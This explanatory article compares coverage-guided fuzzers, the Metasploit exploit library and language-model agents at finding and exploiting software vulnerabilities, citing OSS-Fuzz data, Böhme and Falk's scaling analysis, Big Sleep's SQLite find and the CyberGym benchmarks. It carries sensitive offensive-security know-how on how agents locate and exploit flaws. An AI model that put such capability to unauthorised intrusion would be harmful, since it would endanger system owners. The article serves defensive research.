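# Language models in offensive cybersecurity, compared with fuzzers and exploit libraries such as Metasploit

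## What fuzzers, exploit libraries and language-model agents do

Offensive cybersecurity is the practice of finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. Criminals and intelligence services do it to steal or sabotage. Security researchers and penetration testers (people an organisation hires to attack its own systems) do much the same work so that the owner can fix what they find. For decades, skilled people did the hard parts by hand, with help from two kinds of software. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Exploit libraries, of which Metasploit is the best known, contain ready-made attack code for previously discovered weaknesses. In the past few years, people have also started using language models, which are neural networks that read and write text and code and can now also run software and act on the results.

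### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts both coding errors and design mistakes as vulnerabilities. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as a crash or control of the machine.

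A hotel reception with a row of pigeonholes for guests' post can illustrate vulnerabilities, exploits and crashes. The handbook tells clerks to put each delivery in the guest's pigeonhole, but it omits a check that the delivery fits. This missing check is the vulnerability. A thick bundle for Room 12 therefore spills into the next pigeonhole, where the manager leaves instructions for the staff. An exploit is a bundle of exactly the right thickness, with a slip on top that reads "free breakfast for Room 12", so that the slip lands among the manager's instructions and the clerks obey it. A crash is what happens when a clumsier bundle only muddles the papers and reception closes for the morning.

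A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers. Once the developers learn of it, they release a patch. The vulnerability is then public, and any system that has not installed the patch still has it. Security researchers call a publicly known vulnerability that many systems have not yet patched an N-day, or in some papers a "one-day".

One kind of memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes past the end of the memory it set aside for a piece of data, into whatever is stored next to it. C and C++ allow this, while some newer languages, such as Rust, prevent most memory-safety errors before the program runs. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, cite an analysis of C and C++ projects in which about 40% of vulnerabilities were memory-related, with an average severity of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the rest. Many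 other vulnerabilities don't involve memory errors. For example, an online shop might show one customer another customer's invoice without crashing.

Comparing these tools requires separating two jobs: finding unknown flaws and exploiting known ones. Someone looking for an unknown flaw can't be sure there is one, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there isn't. Someone exploiting a known flaw starts with a description of it, and sometimes a published fix, but still has to build something that works on a particular machine. The effort this takes varies a great deal. According to CSET, an exploit for a simple web application flaw often takes a few lines of code, while a memory-safety exploit may have to arrange the target's memory in advance and get past defences that do not appear in the vulnerable source code. Defenders exploit flaws too, since attacking a patched program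 is one way to test the patch.

A fuzzer only finds vulnerabilities, by producing inputs that make a program fail. Someone still has to work out whether an attacker could do more with such an input than cause the failure. Metasploit is almost entirely for exploiting vulnerabilities. Language-model agents attempt both tasks, so a fair test compares them with fuzzers at finding vulnerabilities and with exploit libraries at exploiting them.

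### Fuzzers and OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing had crude beginnings. In the early 1990s, as *Raise or Check?* (2026) recounts, Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs, and more than 24% of them crashed. Purely random input has an obvious weakness, though. An image reader rejects a file whose opening bytes are wrong, so nearly all random files stop at the door and the code further in never runs. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets round this by using feedback from the program under test. Take a library that opens pictures:

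1. Someone supplies starting inputs, known as the corpus. For a picture library this might be a handful of small, valid image files.
2. The fuzzer picks one and varies it, for instance by changing a few bytes, deleting a stretch or joining two files together.
3. It runs the library on the result and records which parts of the code were active. The common fuzzers record "edges", meaning steps from one block of instructions to the next.
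4. If the new file reached an edge that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus as raw material for further variation. If not, the fuzzer throws it away.
5. During every run an oracle checks for failure. This is usually a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stops the program the moment it touches memory it should leave alone. When that happens, the fuzzer saves the file that caused it.

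The fuzzer then returns to step 2, often hundreds or thousands of times a second. Over many rounds, the corpus fills with files that reach deeper into the library, although the fuzzer has no representation of what a picture is or what the code is for. Its strength is the number of inputs it can try, but the number it needs rises steeply when a flaw requires a rare combination of conditions.

Coverage feedback is also coarse. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, written by one of the company's security researchers, includes a toy web server in which a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without triggering a divide-by-zero error that occurs for only one value of one field. The coverage record still showed the function as covered. Edge coverage also ignores the order in which blocks run, so two very different program states can produce identical coverage. Fuzzers typically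 limit each run to between 1 and 10 milliseconds, so they will almost never find a flaw that takes several seconds to appear.

Fuzzers' bug reports are trustworthy because each comes with an input that makes the program fail, and the maintainer can run it again. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work at Google, claim a "near-zero false positive rate" for the company's fuzzing service. Some failures, however, do not recur when the input is run again. Shirai and colleagues found these rare in Rust projects, where the median project could reproduce about 98.8% of its bugs, and more common in Go projects.

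A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that someone writes to pass each generated input to the code under test (Google calls it a fuzz target). *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of a harness for libpng, a PNG image library. The harness loads and processes each PNG file that the fuzzer generates. A fuzzer cannot test code that no harness reaches, however long it runs. GStreamer, the multimedia framework behind the GNOME desktop, had been under continuous fuzzing for seven years when the GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active fuzzers covering around 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, the encryption library, had 139 fuzzers.

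Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run this process free of charge for open-source projects. Five months later it covered 47 projects and ran 10 trillion test inputs a day, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). *Raise or Check?* gives 1,320 projects for August 2025, and Shirai and colleagues count 1,311 a month later. As of May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to the project page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

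According to Shirai and colleagues, a project's developers write the harnesses and upload build instructions to OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds the project, once a day by default, and passes it to ClusterFuzz, a system that spreads fuzzing over many machines. When a fuzzer triggers a bug, ClusterFuzz files a report with the crash details, an estimate of severity and the range of code changes that probably introduced it. The report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug. ClusterFuzz also retests old bugs to check that they have not returned.

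On most days, continuous fuzzing finds no bugs. Across 559 projects and almost a million builds, Shirai and colleagues found a median of roughly one bug per 50 builds. They excluded projects with fewer than ten recorded bugs, which made up more than half of those enrolled. Some of the excluded projects had only recently joined. For the others, the researchers thought faulty set-ups or shallow harnesses more likely than clean code, which fits what happened with GStreamer. Fuzzing tends to find bugs early in a project's enrolment. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, reports that a substantial number of bugs predated enrolment and were found soon after it.

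The bugs a fuzzer finds depend on what its oracle can detect. In one experiment that Shirai and colleagues review, researchers planted over 100 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and ran 13 fuzzers on them. The fuzzers were best at finding memory corruption and mishandled resources, and worse at finding arithmetic errors. A study of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs found that 52% mainly made software unavailable, through crashes, hangs or exhausted memory. Such bugs deserve fixing, but many would let an attacker do little more than crash the program.

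### Metasploit

Security researcher HD Moore started Metasploit in 2003 as a personal website for sharing security information with other professionals. He released version 1.0 of the software on October 6 of that year, with 11 exploits. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), the developers had rewritten the whole framework in another programming language by March 2007, when it had 177 exploits, and it grew to 716 in August 2011 and 1,000 in December 2012.

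Rapid7, a security company in Boston, bought Metasploit in October 2009. In Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009), Moore explained the sale by saying that volunteers were sending in more work than a few people could process in their spare time, and that almost a year had passed since the last stable release. Rapid7 hired Moore and a second developer to work on Metasploit full time and promised to keep it open source. Rapid7 (2014) counted 17 contributors in 2009 and about 150 in 2014, although some in the community had doubted that outsiders would keep giving their work to a company.

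Metasploit's library is nearly 25 years old and still grows as fast as people write and check modules. It held about 4,500 exploits and supporting tools when Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* appeared in July 2026, up from 1,726 in December 2012. Contributors had added 422 modules in the latest two years, or about four a week. In 2012 they were already adding four exploits a week, not counting supporting tools.

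A Metasploit module is a self-contained piece of code for one task. Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* distinguishes several kinds. Exploit modules use a particular vulnerability to gain access to a machine. Auxiliary modules do jobs such as scanning, and post-exploitation modules collect information or extend access once the tester is inside. The payload, the code that runs on the target after the exploit succeeds, is a separate module, so a tester can combine one exploit with different payloads. The user has to find out which machines are on the network and what software and versions they run, though a scanner can gather much of this. Choosing a module is then mostly a matter of looking up the software and version, and the user doesn't need to understand how the exploit works.

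That convenience depends on work done beforehand. Under Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines*, an exploit module should give the user a working command prompt on the target and need very little configuration. Its author should list only systems on which they have tested it and, where it is easy to do so, include a check that tells the user whether a target is vulnerable before any attack. If the exploit is for special hardware, or for software that reviewers cannot get for free, the author submits a recording of network traffic to show that it works. The guidelines also allow exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities, so the library is not purely a collection of N-days. Rapid7's policy is to release such an exploit 90 days after contacting the vendor.

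Rapid7 staff and outside volunteers share the right to merge new code into Metasploit, and its committer rules discourage them from merging their own work unless someone else has reviewed it. Rapid7's *How Metasploit's 3-Step Quality Assurance Process Gives You Peace Of Mind* describes two more checks: bug reports from users who run the newest code, and weekly automated tests before each stable release. The committers justify this openness by their belief that public discussion of security flaws benefits everyone, which critics of publishing exploits have long disputed.

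Every exploit module also carries a rank. The definitions in the documentation of Metasploit come to this:

| Rank | What it means | Stated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | The exploit never crashes the service it attacks | None |
| Great | It has a default target, and it detects the right target itself or checks the version first | None |
| Good | Its default target is the common case for this type of software, but it does not detect the target | None |
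| Normal | It is otherwise reliable, but needs a specific, less common version that it cannot reliably detect | None |
| Average | It is generally unreliable or difficult to use | 50% or more on common platforms |
| Low | It is nearly impossible to use on common platforms | Under 50% |
| Manual | It is unstable or difficult and mostly just crashes the target, or it is useless until the user configures it specifically | 15% or lower, for the unstable kind |

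Only the bottom three of Metasploit's reliability ranks are defined by a percentage. The upper four depend on how the exploit is built, so "excellent" describes an exploit's safety more than a measured success rate. Rapid7 (2012) made a stronger claim for an older, five-star version of the scale, saying that a top-rated exploit opens a session every time, "barring environmental factors". This exception is broad, since it covers firewalls and unusual installations. Memory-corruption exploits rarely get the top rank, because a wrong guess about the target's memory tends to crash the service. Rapid7 recommends using only exploits ranked great or excellent on live systems.

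Module authors now fill in a more detailed label in addition to the letter grade, which cannot describe everything a tester needs to know. Metasploit's *Definition of Module Reliability Side Effects and Stability* has separate entries for whether a module may crash a service or the whole operating system, whether the system restarts afterwards, and what traces the module leaves behind.

### Language-model agents

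A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Early attempts to find vulnerabilities with one stopped there. Researchers gave the model some code and asked what was wrong with it, and the models, as CSET describes them, invented flaws and lost track of how complicated programs run. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reads the results and decides what to do next. The software that gives it the tools, a memory and a task is its scaffold. (Practitioners often call this a harness too, though it has nothing to do with a fuzzer's harness.)

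A language-model agent looking for a flaw reads the source code, or a recent change to it, and guesses where the flaw might be. For example, it may find a function that copies data and seems never to check the length. It then writes an input that should cause trouble if the guess is right, and runs the program on it. If the program fails as predicted, the agent has found a flaw and has an input that demonstrates it. If it doesn't, the error message or the program's output may show why. Perhaps an earlier function had already checked the length. The agent then revises or drops the guess and reads on. When the flaw is already public, the agent starts from the published description and uses the same cycle of guessing and testing to try to produce a working exploit.

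A fuzzer sends a program thousands of malformed inputs and watches for crashes or other unusual behavior. Metasploit is a library of exploits that people have already written for specific unpatched versions of software. A language-model agent can read a program's code, spot a missing check and send a single input to test it.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes how Google runs both a fuzzer and an agent on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in its Chrome browser. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously on many machines and usually reaches new code within a few hours. BigSleep, the agent, runs once a day to review the latest code changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. Both submit their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorts the crashes before filing any reports.

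An agent that goes through such a step has an oracle, as a fuzzer does. Other agents produce a written argument that the reader has to evaluate. Kilian and Ingram complain that purely agentic scanners often produce many false positives, which take up maintainers' time, and that continuous scanning with the strongest models is too expensive for most projects. Google runs OSS-Fuzz and so has an interest in defending it. A written argument can still be useful, because an agent can report flaws that no sanitizer would detect, such as a shop showing a customer someone else's invoice.

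The findings are also delivered differently. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, which periodically scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Stenberg, who works on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the idea comes from OSS-Fuzz. His project enrolled within weeks and received a written report on each finding, with a reproducer (a file or script that makes the flaw appear) and often a suggested patch.

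Agents also use the older tools, which complicates any comparison. In CSET's example, an agent studies a library, writes new harnesses for it, runs an ordinary fuzzer and interprets the crashes. Google has used language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz since 2023. In 2024 it reported that this work had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and the existing human-written harnesses could not reach it. More recently, Google added an agent called CodeMender to handle the crashes that OSS-Fuzz finds. It investigates several possible causes of a crash in parallel and drafts a patch, which a Google engineer currently reviews before it is sent out.

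Metasploit also has an interface for agents, added in version 6.5. Twelve of its functions only look things up, such as searching for modules, and are on by default. Another four can run modules or act on a compromised machine, and are off until the user enables them. An agent with that access can use a tested exploit instead of writing its own, so its success may be due more to the library than to the model. Researchers comparing the tools need to state which ones the agent had.

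The table compares the tools as they work alone.

| | Coverage-guided fuzzer | Exploit library (Metasploit) | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input needed** | A program that can run, a harness and usually some starting inputs | The address of a target and knowledge of the software and version it runs | Source code, a running program or the description of a known flaw, plus a task and a scaffold |
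| **Output** | Inputs that make the program fail, with crash details | Access to the target machine, if the exploit works | A written report, often with a reproducer or a patch; for a known flaw, an attempted exploit |
| **Type of flaw covered** | Mostly unknown flaws that an oracle can detect, above all memory-safety errors, crashes and hangs | Almost entirely known flaws for which someone has written a module | Unknown and known flaws, including errors of logic that cause no crash |
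| **Skill required of the user** | Programming skill to write harnesses and read coverage reports; security knowledge to judge the crashes | Enough to identify the target and choose a module; none in writing exploits | Little to start a scan through a ready-made service; considerable to tell real findings from false positives |

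## How each tool searches, in theory

Usually, very few of the inputs a program accepts will break it. Fuzzers and agents have to search for those inputs, while an exploit library contains ones that people have already found.

### Guessing a four-byte value

Suppose a program reads four bytes and crashes only if they match one exact value. Four bytes have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A fuzzer that guesses at random needs that many tries on average, which takes about 50 days at 1,000 tries a second.

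Feedback makes the problem far easier. If the program checks the bytes one after another, each correct byte lets it run a little further, and this shows up in the coverage record. The fuzzer can then find the bytes one at a time, with 256 tries for each on average, or about a thousand in all, which takes roughly a second. A person or agent who reads the source code can see the value in the comparison and needs only one try.

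Marcel Böhme (2023), of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, uses nearly the same example in a talk. His fuzzer picks which byte to change at random, so finding each correct byte takes about 1,000 tries. It also picks at random among the inputs it has saved, which wastes tries on the older ones. It needs about 10,000 tries in total, or 4,000 if it favours the saved input that reaches the rarest path. These figures assume that the program checks one byte at a time. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three correct bytes produces the same coverage as one with none, and the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries unless it also records the values that the program compares.

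Reading the code isn't always faster, though. White-box fuzzing, an older technique, analyses a program and works out an input for each path through it. Böhme's example has only five paths, so this takes about three inputs on average. But the program is so small that his computer can generate 4 billion random inputs in 6.3 seconds, so blind guessing is faster if the analysis takes longer than that. It is also faster than an agent that spends several minutes reading the code. For an eight-byte value, however, blind guessing on the same computer would take about 850 years, while byte-by-byte feedback would need about 2,000 tries and an agent that reads the code would still need one.

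### Why each new bug costs a fuzzer more

Real programs have many flaws, some much easier to trigger than others. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how many more bugs a fuzzer finds when it has more machines. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but a steady increase in the number of new bugs found in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If each doubling yields one new bug, ten new bugs take about 1,000 times as many machines.

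They illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

Suppose a fuzzer tries random inputs, each with a chance p of triggering a particular bug. After n inputs, the chance that it has found the bug is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of bugs found is the sum of these chances over all the bugs in the program. If one input in a million triggers a bug, the fuzzer has a 1% chance of finding it within 10,000 inputs and will almost certainly find it within 10 million. Suppose a program has one bug that takes a million inputs to find on average, another that takes 2 million, another that takes 4 million, and so on. Each time the total number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer finds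 roughly one more bug, so each new bug takes about twice as many additional inputs as the one before.

Böhme and Falk tested how fuzzing scales with more machines by running two coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of over four years of processor time. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the number of machines added almost the same number of vulnerabilities found. They calculated that 512 machines would cut the time to find the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute.

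The results for 512 machines are estimates, made by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so real runs would take longer. In a preliminary trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their inputs scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

The exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find more bugs also depends on how much the bugs vary in rarity. Böhme and Falk assume a power law, with a few common bugs and many very rare ones. If only one bug were left, or if all the bugs were equally rare, the chance of finding a given bug would at first rise roughly in proportion to the number of machines, then more slowly as it approached 100%. Their mathematical argument covers only blind fuzzers, and the evidence for coverage-guided fuzzers is experimental.

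Some practitioners who commented on the paper objected that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format triggers many bugs more often than one that changes bytes at random. Böhme and Falk agree, and recommend building better fuzzers over buying more machines. A language model can also help by writing new harnesses, because a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code that no harness reaches.

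### Exploit libraries look up the answer

A Metasploit module for the four-byte program would contain the four bytes, so it would work the first time, whether its author had needed 50 days or one second to find them. If the program's developers changed the value, the module would stop working.

An exploit library therefore has no chance of success unless it contains a module that matches the target. Rapid7's top-ranked modules are close to certain to work against a matching target, barring obstacles such as firewalls, but some lower-ranked modules work less than half the time. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* (2009) introduced a way to exclude exploits below a chosen rank, so a user can trade some of the catalogue for more reliable and less disruptive exploits.

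If modules exist for 30% of the vulnerable machines on a network and work on 90% of those, they will open 27% of the vulnerable machines, and trying again will add little. More computers let the user attack more targets at once, but they don't increase the number of flaws the library covers. Whoever finds a flaw and writes the module does the work of searching.

### Repeated runs of an agent

An agent guesses from what it has read and tests its guesses by running the program. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, adds that an agent can remember which guesses have failed.

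Reading the code lets an agent concentrate on the places most likely to contain bugs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes the company's tests of one of its models on real software. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. Reading can also reveal flaws that random inputs almost never trigger, such as one in the video library FFmpeg that fuzzers had missed.

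A single run may still be unlikely to find a particular flaw. If each run has a chance p of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, 100 runs give about an 87% chance of at least one success, and reaching 99% takes 228 runs.

This is the same formula as for a fuzzer and a single bug, with runs in place of inputs. A fuzzer can succeed with a tiny p because it makes so many tries. An agent makes far fewer, so it needs a much higher p. Suppose an agent's run takes an hour and has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw. In that hour, a fuzzer making 1,000 tries a second gets through 3.6 million inputs, and it has the same 2% chance if about one input in 180 million triggers the flaw. The fuzzer makes better use of the hour if the flaw is easier to trigger than that, and the agent does if it is harder. (An hour of an agent's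 time may also cost much more.)

The cost of a discovery includes the failed runs. Carlini and colleagues spent almost $20,000 on about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they couldn't have known in advance which run it would be. Other runs produced several dozen more findings.

The figure of 87% assumes that the runs are independent, and they rarely are. Runs of the same model on the same task tend to notice and miss the same things. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, give a rule of thumb for this, in which k runs with correlation ρ are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that one run's result gives no clue to another's, while 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. For 100 runs with a 2% chance each, the rule gives:

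| Correlation between runs | Equivalent number of independent runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |

Shah and colleagues call the adjustment crude, so the middle rows are rough estimates. Still, even a small correlation can greatly reduce the benefit of many runs.

Training can make a model's runs more alike. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "yes" a 70% chance of being correct and "no" 30%. Training that rewards only the accuracy of single answers pushes the model towards "yes" every time. This improves its first answer but makes the second and third almost useless. Anthropic's researchers spread their agents out by giving each one a different file to focus on, which also reduced duplicate findings.

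Flaws also differ in difficulty, so an average success rate can mislead. Suppose an agent finds one flaw in 20% of runs and never finds nine others. Its average success rate is 2%, but 100 runs on each flaw would find only one of the ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a less extreme version of this when language models made repeated attempts at mathematical problems. The chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially on any single problem, but the average over all the problems shrank much more slowly, as a power law, because a few very hard problems remained unsolved for a long time. The exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk describe has a similar origin, since in both cases the easy successes come first and later effort goes mostly into the hard ones.

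*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model works on each problem until it solves it, the hard ones can use up most of the budget. Moving on after each failed attempt and coming back later solves more problems for the same money. The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that the checker is right often enough. Searching for unknown flaws is harder, because a file with no flaw looks the same as one whose flaw is hard to find.

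Finding a bug takes only one successful run, but other tasks need consistent success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* distinguishes the chance that at least one run succeeds from the chance that all of them do. With a 90% success rate and ten independent runs, at least one success is almost certain, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. The same arithmetic applies to an intrusion with ten steps that must all work the first time. An attacker can't always retry a step, since a failed exploit may crash the target or alert its owner.

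### Why an oracle matters

Repeated runs are useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Suppose that of 100 runs, two find a real flaw and ten report a flaw that doesn't exist. A computer with an oracle can discard the ten. Otherwise, a person has to check all twelve reports to find the two real flaws, and a thousand runs would produce 120 reports.

A sanitizer can check whether a memory error reported by an agent is real. The agent can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but it then has to produce an input that makes the real program fail. Carlini and colleagues used a sanitizer called AddressSanitizer, and report that all 112 bugs an earlier Anthropic model had found in Firefox were real.

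Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* that a check has to match the threat researchers claim to have found. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error, but it can't show that a stranger could trigger the error over the internet or use it to take control. Anthropic's researchers had another agent filter out bugs that were real but unimportant, and professional security testers checked the most serious bugs before the company reported them.

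Flaws of logic or authorisation are harder to confirm. If an online shop shows a customer someone else's invoice, the program does nothing that a sanitizer would detect. An automatic check would need data on who is logged in and who owns the invoice, and a rule that only the owner may see it. If a developer writes that rule as a test, a fuzzer can look for inputs that break it, but some flaws exist because nobody thought of the rule.

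A language model can often infer the rule from the code and its documentation. Carlini and colleagues say that their model reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does, but acknowledge that they can't validate the logic bugs it reports nearly as well as the memory errors. If the model has misunderstood the rule, it could repeat the mistake when asked to check its own report. Having another company's model check the report helps less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

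Exploits are usually easier to check than reports of flaws. An exploit meant to open a command prompt on the target either opens one or doesn't, whether it came from Metasploit or an agent. Exploiting a known flaw is therefore well suited to repeated attempts, provided the attacker has a copy of the target to practise on.

Checking a suspected flaw takes effort even when a good oracle exists, and defenders may be able to exploit that. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tests one such defence, RedHerring, on 70 cases from 33 OSS-Fuzz projects. RedHerring uses decoys to draw agents' effort away from real flaws. A fuzzer should be less vulnerable to these decoys because it doesn't choose inputs by judging whether code looks suspicious.

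### What theory cannot settle

The value of p in the formulas can come only from experiments, and it depends on more than the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, put a very small language model into a system with hand-written pattern detection and a prepared collection of exploits. The system found all nine flaws the researchers had planted in a program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model produced no confirmed crash for any of them. This was a single artificial target, but it shows that crediting a model with the success rate of a whole system can be misleading.

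The number of inputs is a natural measure of a fuzzer's effort, but it is unclear how to measure an agent's. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compared agents across 84 searches for bugs in the core of Windows. The number of distinct bugs found had almost no correlation with the number of functions the agent inspected (−0.04) and only a weak one with the number of test runs it made (+0.29). Counting runs is therefore a poor way to compare agents, though more runs may still help any one agent, since these searches involved different models and targets.

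More time may not help agents much. *Discovery or Memorization?* gave them a larger budget for ten tasks that involved flaws in the business rules of real software. The agents succeeded in 8 of 139 attempts, and five of those successes came within the ordinary limits of 20 minutes and $5. Seven tasks remained unsolved. Nobody can tell from failures alone whether a task needs a few more attempts or is beyond the agent.

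Researchers also can't predict from theory how many of the same bugs fuzzers and agents will find. If agents mostly find the bugs that fuzzers find easily, they will add little to a project that has been fuzzed for years, but if they find different ones, they could be most useful where fuzzing has stopped producing results. Both possibilities fit the formulas, so researchers have to run the two tools on the same code and compare the results.

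## Experiments that compare language models with fuzzers at finding bugs

A fair comparison would give a fuzzer and an agent the same programs and computing budget, have an expert set up each one, and count the bugs each finds. Most published experiments do not meet this standard. In many, only the agent runs, and it is tested on bugs that a fuzzer found earlier or on code that a fuzzer has already searched. In others, the fuzzer had a poor harness or the agent's cost was not reported. Tests on old bugs are also unreliable because the model's training data may include the bug reports.

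### The SQLite flaw

An early comparison came from Big Sleep, the Google agent that now reviews changes to V8. Google Project Zero (2024), a team that looks for zero-days, reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine. The team believed this was the first public example of an agent finding an unknown flaw of this kind in widely used software.

The engineers had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to find related bugs that the developers might have missed. Security researchers call this variant analysis. It is easier than an open-ended search because the agent starts with a specific kind of bug to look for.

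SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses the special value −1 for a row's own identifier. One function treated −1 as an ordinary column number, so it wrote to memory just before the start of a short list. The agent began with a vague suspicion about other functions and adjusted its test queries until the program crashed. It explained the cause accurately only after the crash. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard about it, and no official release contained it.

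The engineers looked into why OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed the flaw. The harness that OSS-Fuzz used left out the optional feature that contained the flaw. A second harness included an older version of the function, without the flaw. The engineers then ran AFL on the same program they had given the agent, after checking that the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 hours of processor time, or about 19 hours on an eight-core desktop. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only from a starting input very close to the one that causes the crash, because coverage gave it little guidance.

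AFL was a weak baseline. It ran for only 150 hours, while some OSS-Fuzz projects have received hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. AFL also changes text without knowing the grammar of SQL, the database query language, so SQLite immediately rejects most of the results. The engineers acknowledged this, and thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as good as their agent at finding vulnerabilities. They didn't report the agent's computing time. Training data is less of a concern because the flaw was new, although the model clearly knew SQLite well.

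### Harnesses written by language models

Fuzzers missed the SQLite flaw partly because of how people had set them up, and a model can help with the setup too. In 2023, the models Google used for this only drafted a harness and corrected it until it compiled. Later versions also ran the harness, fixed obvious mistakes, fuzzed for longer and investigated the cause of any crashes.

These harnesses had reached additional code in 160 projects by January 2024 and in 272 by November, adding more than 370,000 lines of coverage in total. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. This work led to the discovery of the 26 vulnerabilities described earlier, including the old one in OpenSSL.

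One of the 26 was in cJSON, a library that reads JSON, in a function that a human-written harness already tested. Google says this can happen because a harness can cover a function without testing it under every setting.

This is good evidence that better harnesses help, because the fuzzers had already searched these projects for a long time without finding the bugs. It is weaker evidence that a model was necessary, because Google did not ask experts to write new harnesses for the same projects, and some of the gain may have come from having any new harness. Even when a new harness lets a fuzzer reach more code, the fuzzer finds only bugs that an oracle can detect.

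### Bugs that fuzzers had already found

The largest tests of agents use old bugs from OSS-Fuzz, each of which comes with an input that causes the crash and a patch that stops it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,507 of these bugs from 188 projects. In the main version of the test, an agent gets the source code from before the patch and a description of the flaw, usually about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. Without the second condition, the agent could get credit for an unrelated bug.

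When Wang and colleagues ran CyberGym, the best result was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Scores have since risen so far that the test is nearly useless for ranking the strongest systems. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst is a security company with an unpublished test of its own, so it has some interest in seeing CyberGym retired, but its reasons are specific. Some of the remaining failures come from descriptions that don't match the patch or from limits of the test software, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean very little. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar problem in comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Both models were close to the maximum on many tests, so their scores didn't show a large difference in their ability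 to develop exploits.

A score of 90% on CyberGym does not mean that an agent can find 90% of the bugs that fuzzers find. The description tells the agent what is wrong and roughly where. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving an older model, GPT-4.1, different amounts of information:

| Information given, besides the source code | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| A description of the flaw | 9.4% |
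| The description and a record of where the program crashed | 13.1% |
| All of this, plus the patch | 17.1% |

When an agent gets no description of the bug, its task is much closer to what a fuzzer does. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way on 920 OSS-Fuzz bugs from 139 projects. An agent gets the code and the tools to build and run it, and has to find a bug, trigger it and write a patch within 90 minutes and for no more than $10. The researchers then check whether the project's own tests still pass and whether the patch also stops the crash that OSS-Fuzz originally found.

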